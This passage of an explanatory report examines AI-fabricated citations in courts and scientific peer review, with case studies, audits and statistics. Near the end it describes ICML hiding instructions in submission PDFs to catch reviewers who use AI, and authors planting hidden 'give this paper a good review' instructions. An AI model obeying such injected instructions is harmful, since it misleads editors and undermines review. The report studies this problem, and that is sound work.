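The more worrying result is about how authors divide their effort between being right and looking right. Looking right is rewarded only when nobody checks. As checks become rarer, the expected reward for looking right grows until it exceeds the reward for even the first hour of careful work. An author who wants only a high score then does no careful work. This threshold doesn't depend on a journal's past reliability, so a respected journal could be close to it. In the damage formula, *e* would then rise as *d* fell, and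 a calculation using last year's error share would underestimate the damage.

You et al. have no data yet, but they propose estimating the pressure from submission counts, reviewers' hours and the time it takes to reproduce results. They say that fields where scores keep tracking quality despite high pressure and noisy judgments would count against their model. The model assumes that authors care only about their scores and face no penalty if a check exposes them. Signers who have a conscience or could lose a licence should hold out longer than these authors.

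### The weakest safeguard

In a product, a good value on one criterion can make up for a bad value on another. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, reject that kind of trade-off in a proposed standard called Verification Coverage, which concerns whether an organisation may use an AI system for a particular job. It has six requirements:

- most real use falls within the job that was authorised
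- someone can check the outputs
- someone monitors failures after release
- a named party is responsible
- the people affected can get reasons and appeal
- the organisation has decided in advance what would make it withdraw the system

Failing any one of them blocks authorisation, however well the system does on the others.

The requirements set out by Konrad and colleagues cover things the damage formula leaves out, especially the right to appeal, but they are much less useful for ranking. Konrad and colleagues grade five areas as high, medium or low on each requirement. Every area has at least one low, so ranking areas by their weakest grade puts medicine, which has one low, level with criminal justice, which has four. They describe the grades as illustrative rather than measured, although some rest on data. Medicine's low grade for monitoring, for example, reflects a review in which only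 62 of 692 approved AI devices had a prospective study planned for after release.

The standard also assumes that an organisation has chosen to deploy an AI system. When a self-represented litigant pastes chatbot text into a filing, the court has no deployment to approve or withdraw.

### Do the scores give false precision?

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to rank the ways a product might fail. The method traditionally scores severity, frequency and detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three. The trade magazine Quality Digest calls this "bad math" because the scores only put things in order, so an 8 for severity needn't be twice as bad as a 4. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*, the American and German car industry bodies dropped the multiplied score in 2019 and now sort problems into high, medium and low priority.

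The damage formula avoids that objection only if its inputs are real quantities. Counts and shares are, and so is harm if a score of 20 means twenty times the damage of a score of 1, measured in money or another common unit, rather than a grade someone picked from a list.

That leaves the problem of inputs that are real quantities but badly estimated. A sensible test is to ask how wrong each one would have to be before the ranking changed. For the small procedure, with everything else held fixed:

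| Input | Value used | Value at which the two settings tie |
|---|---|---|
| Number of submissions | 5,000 | 278 |
| Error share | 2% | 0.11% |
| Catch rate | 10% | 95% |
| Harm | 20 | 1.1 |
| Spread | 2 | 0.11, which is impossible because the first decision counts as 1 |

Even if the courts caught no errors, their total would rise only to 2,000 units, well short of 3,600. So a large mistake in any one input would not change the ranking.

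Errors in several estimates at once are more likely to change the ranking. If the comparison between the two settings could be off by a factor of three either way on each of *e*, 1 − *d*, *h* and *s* (a 95% range, with independent, log-normal errors), the small procedure would still come out worse more than 99 times in 100. With a factor of ten, it would do so about 89 times in 100. If the gap had been twofold instead of eighteenfold, the ranking would hold only about 73 times in 100 with a factor of three and 62 times with a factor of ten. A twofold gap between two settings is therefore best reported as a tie.

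Naito tested a different ranking in this way. In 91% of simulations, a plan to limit submissions and discourage long, complicated ones delayed overload longer than adding review capacity alone. When Naito assumed that the rule discouraging complexity was weak and stopped working within five years, the plan delayed overload longer in only 20% of simulations, while adding capacity alone did so in 31% and the rest were tied. Naito cautions that the 91% only summarises the ranges assumed in the simulations.

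A mistake as large as the one in İlter's first audit would reverse even the eighteenfold gap if it affected only one setting. If the same faulty software measured both, much of the mistake would cancel out, because the ranking depends only on the ratio between them. Comparing settings with a single method, even a crude one, is therefore safer than using the best available figure for each.

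## What have AI errors done in the courts?

Courts have unusually good public records of AI errors because judges publish their reasons and often mention false citations they find. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in the federal court in Manhattan. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and when the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered copies, the passenger's lawyers submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also written. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes his finding of "conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court".

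Eight days before *Mata*, another American judge ruled on a filing in which a plaintiff without a lawyer cited several fake cases, as eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) points out.

### From one brief to 2,334 decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions like these. It held 149 in June 2025 and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

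Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated content. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use, and doesn't try to list every fake citation. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers that Vaquill counted in October, only 116 recorded a professional sanction.

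The total is a minimum because, like the Canadian research mentioned earlier, the database covers only errors that judges notice and write about. It also misses unpublished decisions. In one Kansas case the judge warned a self-represented litigant without establishing whether the brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin's own citation-checking software found at least two. (Charlotin offers demonstrations of the software to interested readers, so has some interest in showing what courts miss.)

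UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the database held about 720 federal decisions at the start of June 2026. American federal courts receive roughly 247,000 civil cases a year, excluding those brought by prisoners. Even if all 720 decisions came from one year's cases, they would make up about 0.3% of the total. If nine errors in ten went unnoticed, the share would still be under 3%. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

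The numbers also seem to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth, and largely credits better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but the recent quarters are incomplete. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November but held only 117 decisions from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were decisions from earlier quarters. The decline may therefore be smaller than it looks. It could also be partly because a smaller share of errors is being caught, if newer tools invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, since misdescriptions take longer to find.

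Britain's count of cases was still rising in the autumn. Matthew Lee, a barrister, knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to solve the problem. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 entries in late October, up from 76 eight weeks earlier in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched only published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases with AI problems in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

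### Who gets caught

Most of the people caught have no lawyer. Vaquill counted 885 US entries for self-represented litigants and 587 involving lawyers, about 60% to 40%. In Lee's British collection the split is 64% to 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these figures don't show which group makes more errors. Self-represented litigants bring or defend about 17% of federal civil cases, so they seem to be caught more often per case. But the US entries also cover state courts, where far more people go without a lawyer.

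The number of US entries involving lawyers is growing quickly. By year of decision, Vaquill found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the lawyers in 114 of the US cases, which ran from June 2023 to October 2025. They came from 129 firms and public offices, half of them solo practices and another 40% firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, though Pfefferkorn had to guess some firm sizes. Small and solo practices dominate the American profession, as Pfefferkorn says, so their 90% share is less disproportionate than it sounds. The paper gives no figure for how many lawyers or filings come from small firms generally. The lawyer at fault acted for the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

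Small firms have fewer people to catch a mistake, and the deadline pressure that leads a lawyer to use a chatbot also leaves less time to check what it wrote. Large firms have more people checking but still miss errors. In 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prestigious firms, apologized to a bankruptcy judge for a filing with fabricated citations, according to *A Ceaseless Struggle* from AEI, a Washington think tank.

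Specialist legal tools don't remove the risk. Only 34 of the cases in Pfefferkorn's sample identified the AI tool. Of those, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved tools from Westlaw, one of the two main American legal research services. UNC Law Library cites research by Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate of leading legal research tools at 17% to 33%.

Judges tend to be gentler with people who have no lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 New York state cases in a year, six of them involving self-represented litigants, and found that judges were not imposing big fines on the non-lawyers. This leniency is hard to object to, but it means the group with the most entries has the least to fear from signing a false document.

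### More people are suing without a lawyer

AI may also be changing who goes to court at all. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since late 2004, leaving out prisoners' cases. The self-represented share stayed near 11% for almost two decades and then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September. They compared other measures before and after chatbots:

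| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Docket entries in a self-represented case's first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| The same, when the parties have lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 |
| Self-represented cases that a judge dismissed | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost outright | 19% | 13% |
| Won outright | under 1% | under 1% |

A docket entry is a motion, response, order or other step in the court's record of a case. The last four rows cover cases that ended within 180 days.

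The growth in self-representation came almost entirely from plaintiffs, and was concentrated in types of case where many people already went without lawyers, such as civil rights and foreclosure. The share of self-represented cases barely changed in areas where they were rare, such as patents and insurance. The number of self-represented cases exceeded its previous record in all but six states, so a policy change in one court can't explain the growth.

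To look for AI more directly, Shah and Levy took 200 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from each year between 2019 and 2026. They ran them through Pangram, a detector that estimates from style whether a language model wrote a text and doesn't test whether the text is true. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The sample probably over-represents complaints by lawyers, because it comes from an archive that lawyers, journalists and researchers upload to.

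Shah and Levy say that neither this nor the filing data proves that AI caused the rise. Chatbots became available to everyone at the same time, so there is no group without access for comparison.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Filings were already rising in 2021, household debt was growing, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. The debt explanation fits the data poorly, because those people would be defendants, and the number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896. Georgetown's political explanation fits better. In 2025 the federal government dropped or scaled back many consumer and civil rights cases, which would leave people to sue for themselves. That could account for part of the largest jump, in fiscal 2025, but the share had already reached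 14.5% the year before, under the previous administration.

Georgetown also objects that nobody had benchmarked Pangram on legal text, and that detectors tend to flag people who write in a second language. The 800 older complaints are a reasonably good test of false alarms on legal text. They are a weaker test of the second objection, because self-represented people wrote too few of them. The reply wrongly describes all 1,600 as self-represented filings, which would make the 18% look like a rate for that group. Detectors also miss some AI text, which would make 18% an underestimate.

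AI is probably behind a good part of the rise, though nobody can say how much. It is harder to judge whether the newcomers benefit. *Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied about 2.8 million federal filings and found nearly the same increase, from 11.3% to 16.9%. It also flagged complaints in civil rights and some other statutory cases that showed signs of AI style, using a threshold set on older complaints. After subtracting the expected false alarms, 13.9% of the recent complaints that weren't written on standard forms looked AI-drafted. The flagged complaints cited more sources and came disproportionately from people suing for the first time. Judges were more likely to dismiss them, their cases ended earlier, and the plaintiffs won no more often. *The New Pro Se*, another version of the paper, concludes that AI may widen access to drafting without improving a case's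 legal viability.

This is compatible with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes changed little. If judges dismissed the flagged seventh of complaints 20 percentage points more often than the rest, the overall dismissal rate would rise by only about three points, which is roughly what Shah and Levy saw. The difference in dismissal rates also doesn't show that a chatbot made anyone's case worse. People with weak claims are less likely to find a lawyer, so they may be more likely to use a chatbot.

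Georgetown's strongest objection is to calling people who file without lawyers a burden. They lost outright less often than before and settled more often, and filings by people with lawyers rose too. Shah and Levy call filings by people with lawyers essentially flat, but by their own totals, those people filed 12,890 of the 31,170 additional cases in 2025.

In raw numbers, settlements among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, or about five extra dismissals for every two extra settlements. Some of the people who settled presumably got money or a changed decision they would not otherwise have got, though the records don't show how much. The total number of docket entries made in the first 180 days of self-represented cases rose by 158%. Cases still take the same time to finish,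 so courts are coping for now, but only Congress can create more federal judgeships.

Neither study counted fabricated citations. If AI-drafted complaints contain more citations, as Cohen-Sasson found, the opponent, who usually does the checking in court, has more to check.

### The other side as a free checker

An opposing lawyer has a reason to look up every case in a brief, because a fake one damages the other side's argument and credibility. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the lender's lawyers noticed that the borrower's opening brief cited six cases that didn't exist. The borrower's lawyer blamed formatting errors and cited more fakes in later papers, for a total of 23.

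A recent English case shows how an opponent can catch an error that internal review misses. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, had charged a boy over an alleged offence when he was 11, and his solicitors asked it to reconsider. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue. Her written record referred three times to a 2024 Court of Appeal decision called *R v J*. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. Nobody outside the CPS saw the record until 7 October, when the CPS disclosed it to the boy's lawyers. They found that no such case existed, and by 15 October the prosecutor had signed a witness statement admitting the error.

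The prosecutor said that she had meant a 2009 House of Lords decision, *R v JTB*. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal principles in her record weren't in that case either. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) quotes the judgment, in which the two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but asked whether it mattered to the outcome and wrote, "Our firm answer is no." They considered whether the principles were wrong in law, regardless of the case she had cited for them. Several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the criticisms of the others. The error was therefore not material by the definition used earlier, but it took a High Court hearing to establish that.

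Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the Guardian understood the nonexistent case came from an AI summary in an internet search. The CPS said only that the error arose from legal research on the internet, and the judgment doesn't mention AI.

Opponents and judges sometimes miss fake citations at first. Earlier in 2026 the CPS admitted citing two nonexistent cases while opposing the appeals of two people fighting extradition to Romania. Both citations were before the court when it considered permission to appeal, but nobody spotted them, according to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026). The Law Gazette reported that a junior barrister then copied them into a second document. The error came out before the main hearing, and the judge said it had no effect but might have had serious consequences in other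 circumstances, according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*.

The court gets this checking for free, but the opposing party pays its lawyer to search for cases that don't exist, and courts only sometimes order the other side to reimburse it. In most of the new self-represented cases, a plaintiff without a lawyer is suing someone who can hire one, often a company or a government agency. Shah and Levy worry that federal agencies will fall behind, since AI has cut the cost of suing them faster than the cost of replying.

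When there is no opponent, all the checking falls to the judge. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges alone catch 20% of false citations and opponents catch 80%, independently of each other. Together they catch 84%. Now suppose that 100 false citations are split evenly between contested and uncontested cases:

| | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Contested (50 errors) | 42 | 8 |
| Uncontested (50 errors) | 10 | 40 |

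About four in five recorded errors would come from contested cases, while about four in five missed errors would come from uncontested ones. A database of caught errors would therefore be a poor guide to which courts miss the most.

Default judgments are the clearest example of an uncontested case. A defendant who never responds loses by default, often without anyone checking the plaintiff's papers. Georgetown says that a handful of companies bring most of the predatory debt-collection suits in American state courts and aim to win them this way. It also says there is evidence that corporate filers use AI. This doesn't show that the AI-written claims are false, but a wrong balance or an invented contract term in one would have a good chance of getting through, and state courts handle more than 90% of American civil cases.

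Family cases usually have two sides, but often one or both lack a lawyer. Pfefferkorn found a family-court lawyer whom judges called out in four cases within 30 days, which suggests that judges there notice at least the worst offenders. The Family Court accounts for only 3% of Lee's British collection, but that figure is hard to interpret because many family judgments are never made public. Lee told the Guardian that, for the same reason, the recorded cases may be the "tip of the iceberg".

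The latest additions to Lee's collection include decisions from the immigration chamber of the Upper Tribunal. The government is the opposing party in an immigration appeal, but before the appeal an official usually decides the application on paper. That stage resembles the small procedure in the previous section.

Even in a contested case, some documents get little scrutiny from the opposing side. Bot Mutiny reports that in one English prosecution, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the victim's mother and asked for a statement that would make a judge weep and bring the highest sentence. Defence lawyers can hardly check how a grieving or frightened parent feels the way they can check a legal citation, and few would want to try in front of a judge. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but left the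 four-year sentence in place.

### How two databases contained a fake case

Castel's *Mata* ruling led to a fake opinion entering legal research databases. The ruling named the invented cases and attached one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, as an appendix with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis, which most American lawyers use for research, added the ruling's full text, including the appendix, to their collections. They also added links from the fake opinion to the cases it cited, some of which were fake too.

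Within a few days both services had removed the text, added a disclaimer and put the opinion back as an image that readers can't search or click through. UNC Law Library's account comes from a librarian who was emailing contacts at the companies at the time. The services now put a warning on any decision that discusses a suspected hallucination and don't link the false citation. By 5 June 2026 Lexis had put its warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. Even so, both have occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same volume and page number.

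Other courts have cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 by Westlaw's, but only one has cited *Varghese*, the fake case. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used it in 2026 as an example of the danger while disciplining a lawyer for AI errors. In the damage formula, the spread of *Varghese* beyond the original brief is close to nil.

But *Varghese* was easy to contain because it is probably the most famous fake decision in the world, and a lawyer who cited it in earnest would be caught almost at once. The counts also cover only what courts have written, so a fake case could pass from one lawyer's brief to another's without being counted. The services' warnings depend on somebody suspecting the citation. If a judge unknowingly copies an invented case into an order, as at least one has, the services may treat it as law until someone tries to look it up.

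## What gets through peer review?

Before a journal publishes a scientific paper, two or three reviewers, usually unpaid, read it and advise the editor on whether to accept it. The paper has no opposing lawyer to look for errors, as a court filing usually does. The share of errors that reviewers catch is easier to measure than the share that judges catch, because a journal can plant errors in a manuscript and count how many the reviewers report.

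### How many errors reviewers found before chatbots

In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and two colleagues added eight errors to a paper that the journal was about to publish. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and 221 replied. The median reviewer noticed two errors. Nobody noticed more than five, and 16% noticed none.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger experiment with 607 *BMJ* reviewers and three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. The average reviewer found between 2.58 and 3 of the major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

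One reviewer catches roughly 30% of planted errors. Three reviewers who each caught 30% independently would together catch 66%. Three real reviewers probably catch fewer, because some errors are easier to see and everyone tends to notice the same ones.

Reviewers could also find the planted errors by reading, which is often impossible with an invented experiment. Journals did not design peer review to catch fabrication, and they adopted it more recently than most people assume. *Nature* began requiring outside review of every submission only in 1973, and *The Lancet* in 1976, according to *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes the system as a social contract in which volunteers donate expertise and the field trusts their judgment. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that in a trial of reviewer training at the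 *BMJ*, a review took a little under two hours on average, with or without the training, which is enough time to judge an argument but not to audit the work behind it.

Reviewers also did not usually look up references. About one in four references in medical journals contains some error, according to research cited in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota.

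### Invented references and ordinary mistakes

Since ordinary mistakes are so common, anyone counting invented references has to separate them from those mistakes. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) did this in *HalluCitation Matters* for all 17,842 papers published in 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language technology. Their software extracted 741,656 references, kept those that mentioned the field's own conferences or arXiv, and searched several databases for each title. It flagged 4,104 references, in 2,950 papers, for which no database held a title at least 90% similar. The researchers then checked these by hand, and counted a reference as invented only if they could find no such paper or if the closest match differed in at least two key details, such as title, authors, venue or page numbers.

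Nine out of ten flagged papers contained no invented references. When a paper had only one flagged reference, the software had usually misread the PDF. Only 5% of those papers contained an invented reference, compared with 77% of papers with four or more flagged references. In all, 295 papers contained at least one invented reference: 20 from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six meetings, the share was 3.7%. About two-thirds of those papers were in the main conference or its companion volume, which have stricter review than the workshops. The true numbers are probably higher, because the software skipped references to work outside the field.

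Other computing venues show the same rise. *Testing Our Foundations* started from 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and confirmed 30 as hallucinated, in most cases because more than one detail was wrong. At SIGCSE, one of that field's main conferences, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. GPTZero found more than 50 in papers under review for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, an AI conference. Ansari notes that reviewers had rated some of those papers 8 out of 10.

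*Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), reports the largest audit of medical journals. Topaz also led the test of 26 models described earlier. The team scanned 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. When a reference had a PubMed identifier, software compared its details with the record under that identifier. A language model then set aside mismatches caused by loose wording, such as a shortened title. The team counted a remaining reference as fabricated only if they could not find it in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. Three reviewers checked 500 entries and put the software's precision at 91%, meaning that about one in eleven of its positive findings was wrong.

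One study found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two audits of PubMed Central that reached very different results. Zhao and colleagues estimate that hallucinated references made up 0.27% of all references there by August 2025. The figures from Topaz and colleagues for the last quarter of 2025 work out at about 0.013% of the references they checked, roughly 20 times lower.

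Part of the gap probably arises because Topaz and colleagues could check only the 77% of references that had an identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so many fakes may have been among the 23% they left out. They also did not measure how many fakes their software missed. Zhao and colleagues could have overcounted, because they measured the rise in titles that software can't match, which would include real but obscure sources if authors began citing more of them. The true rate could lie anywhere between the two estimates. The timing is more certain, since both teams, using different methods, found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024.

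Both methods also struggle with fakes that closely resemble real papers. In İlter's re-examination of survey papers, the first automated pass scored 8 of the 13 fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. Two included the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so anyone who clicked the link would have found an article on the right subject.

A journal's prestige gives only modest protection against hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues sorted biomedical journals into ten groups by scientific impact. The top group had noticeably fewer hallucinated references and the bottom group noticeably more, but the eight groups in between showed no clear trend.

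### Errors outside the reference list

Invented experiments do far more damage than invented references, but nobody has counted the experiments on a similar scale. A computer can check whether a reference exists, but showing that an experiment never happened usually requires the raw data or a confession. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* likewise complains that GPTZero's audit of NeurIPS covered only citations, when the more interesting question is whether the papers also contain factual hallucinations.

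Fabricated references can be a sign of a larger problem. In the *Lancet* audit, two people were the core coauthors of 11 papers published in a single surgical journal in 2025. The papers contained 15 fabricated references, on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics, AI-guided nanovaccines and gut bacteria. CIDRAP reports that the audit team considered this consistent with a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. A paper mill could easily remove this evidence by checking the references before selling a paper.

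Some weak papers contain nothing false. Large public health surveys, such as the American NHANES, let anyone test whether a factor is associated with a disease. Suchak and colleagues at the University of Surrey reported in 2025 that papers linking one factor to one condition in NHANES averaged four a year from 2014 to 2021, and that 190 appeared in 2024 by early October. If someone tests 100 unrelated pairs at the usual 5% threshold, about five will look significant by chance, and a language model can turn each into a tidy paper. The data are real, the calculations are right and the references may all exist. A reviewer who receives one of the five has no way of knowing about the 95 tests that found nothing, so even a careful reviewer would probably pass it.

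Papers written entirely by AI have also passed review. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI, with the organisers' agreement, submitted three papers generated by its software to a workshop at ICLR. Reviewers scored one of them high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept a larger share of papers than main conferences, so this was a fairly low bar. Gartenberg and colleagues write that NeurIPS has since let AI-generated research into its program. They attribute this to a 75% rise in submissions between 2023 and 2025, which overwhelmed its human reviewers.

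Many more such papers are arriving. NeurIPS (2026) ran Pangram, the AI-text detector used in the study of court complaints, on submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a view. Pangram classed every passage as AI-written in 28% of the papers, up from 8% a year earlier. The results depend a good deal on the settings, though. When the organisers had the software judge passages of about 100 words instead of 250 to 350, the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The organisers rejected 178 papers without review, arguing that authors who submit AI-generated text leave reviewers to do the work of verifying it.

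### A journal that studied its own submissions

*Organization Science*, a leading management journal, has published the most detailed account of how AI-written text affects an editorial office. Gartenberg and colleagues, who form the journal's AI task force, had access to rejected papers, which outsiders almost never see. They used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to score the abstracts of 6,957 first submissions and the text of 10,389 reviews. The data go back to January 2021 to provide a baseline from before ChatGPT.

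From January 2024 to November 2025 the journal received 42% more papers than in the same stretch two years earlier. Papers with substantial AI writing account for nearly all of the growth. Editors turned most of them away:

| AI score of the abstract | Papers since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
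| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The editors seem to have judged the papers weak, probably without recognising the text as AI-written. Heavy AI use may mostly reflect who wrote the papers. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted the decision. The study measures style and editors' opinions, not errors, so it can't show how many false results the journal stopped.

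To keep stopping weak papers, the journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 senior editors to 60, all of them volunteers. Some deputies now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. In terms of the earlier formula, the journal kept its catch rate up by roughly doubling *K*, the number of papers it can check. A less prestigious journal would find it harder to recruit about 35 more volunteers.

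Rejected papers can still be published elsewhere. Of the 412 rejected papers with scores above 70%, 1.9% have since appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8% of the 4,180 with scores under 15%. Those are about eight and 33 papers, so the difference could be chance, and none of the eight reached a top journal. But an author can keep submitting a paper until a set of reviewers misses the problem, so the catch rate across the whole literature is lower than at any careful journal.

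### Reviewers who promised not to use AI

Reviewers have the same AI tools as authors. At *Organization Science*, more than 30% of reviews now show some AI writing. ICML, a leading AI conference, tried to keep language models out of part of its 2026 reviewing. One group could use them to help understand papers and polish reviews. The other group agreed not to use them at all, and the organisers put nobody in it who had strongly preferred the rule that allowed them.

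*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked whether reviewers had used language models. They put an instruction in the PDF of every submission, invisible to human readers, that told any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by accident. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. A person then read each flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

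ICML's organisers caught 795 reviews that used AI, by 506 people who had agreed not to use it. Of these people, 398 were reviewing as a condition of having a paper of their own considered. ICML rejected the 497 papers attached to them, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted every review by the 51 people who had used AI for more than half of their reviews.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, which includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. The share was higher among reviews by people who had promised not to use it. The trap caught only reviewers who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in the answer, so anyone who rewrote the answer in their own words probably went undetected.

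Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the flagged reviews, and it isn't obvious that they were bad. The AI reviewers in the experiment described earlier together caught 93 of 100 planted errors, a much higher rate than the *BMJ*'s reviewers, though the papers and errors were different. An editor who added an AI review to the human ones would probably catch more errors.

Replacing human reviews is riskier. Gartenberg and colleagues found that reviews with more AI writing gave more attention to theory and less to data, even when they compared reviews of the same manuscript and allowed for each reviewer's habits. Heavily AI-written reviews also covered a narrower range of concerns than human ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three human reviewers each independently catch 30% of errors, and so together catch the 66% worked out above. If two of them hand the job to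 the same chatbot, which catches the same 40% both times, the chatbot and the remaining human together catch only 58%, even though the chatbot is better than either reviewer it replaced. It would have to catch 51% to match the three humans. AI-written reviews don't seem to have affected decisions at *Organization Science* so far. Papers that received them were no more or less likely to be rejected, and Gartenberg and colleagues suspect that editors ignore those reviews.

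The ICML trap also suggests a way for authors to cheat. If most chatbots obey a hidden instruction to include two odd phrases, many will presumably obey one to praise the paper. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, reports in *‘Give this paper a good review’* that such instructions have turned up in published papers.

### After publication

A 2025 paper in the *Lancet* audit compares techniques for reconnecting the urinary tract after surgery. Of its 30 references that were checked, 18 were fabricated, each tailored to the topic and credited to real urologists. In *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, the University of Eastern Finland, which employs one of the audit's researchers, reports that some of these citations have since appeared in other articles and in systematic reviews that inform clinical care.

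Only a few steps separate the fabrication from a surgeon, though neither the university nor the letter to *The Lancet* identifies a patient whose treatment changed. The best example of such harm is still the hydroxychloroquine paper mentioned earlier. It came out before chatbots, and its references had little to do with the problem.

A fabricated reference can also get into the databases that people use to check references. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper on tricking chatbots, supposedly published at ACL 2024. Other papers now cite it. In another case, a wrong identifier for a real paper had spread to hundreds of citations, which suggests that many researchers copy references from databases without opening the paper. So someone may cite an invented paper without using AI.

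The spread of fake references also affects the audits. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, and Topaz and colleagues cleared any reference they could find there. Both methods sensibly avoid false accusations, but the more widely a fake spreads, the more likely it is to pass as real, so the audits are most likely to miss the fakes that do the most damage. Zhao and colleagues also found that the number of Google Scholar entries with citations but no identifiable publication behind them has grown steeply since 2024.

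At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had acted on about 45 of the 2,810 affected papers (1.6%). Many of the papers were only months old, and most publishers presumably didn't know anything was wrong, so this doesn't show that journals are slow to retract. The number they correct now that the audit is out will be a fairer test.

### Does a false reference change anything?

Sakai and colleagues think that journals and conferences should not punish authors for a few invented references. They believe the affected papers were accepted for their substantive contributions, and that a correction is usually enough. This seems fair to someone who copied a bad entry from Google Scholar, but it is less convincing as a defence of the papers, because the researchers didn't assess the papers' quality.

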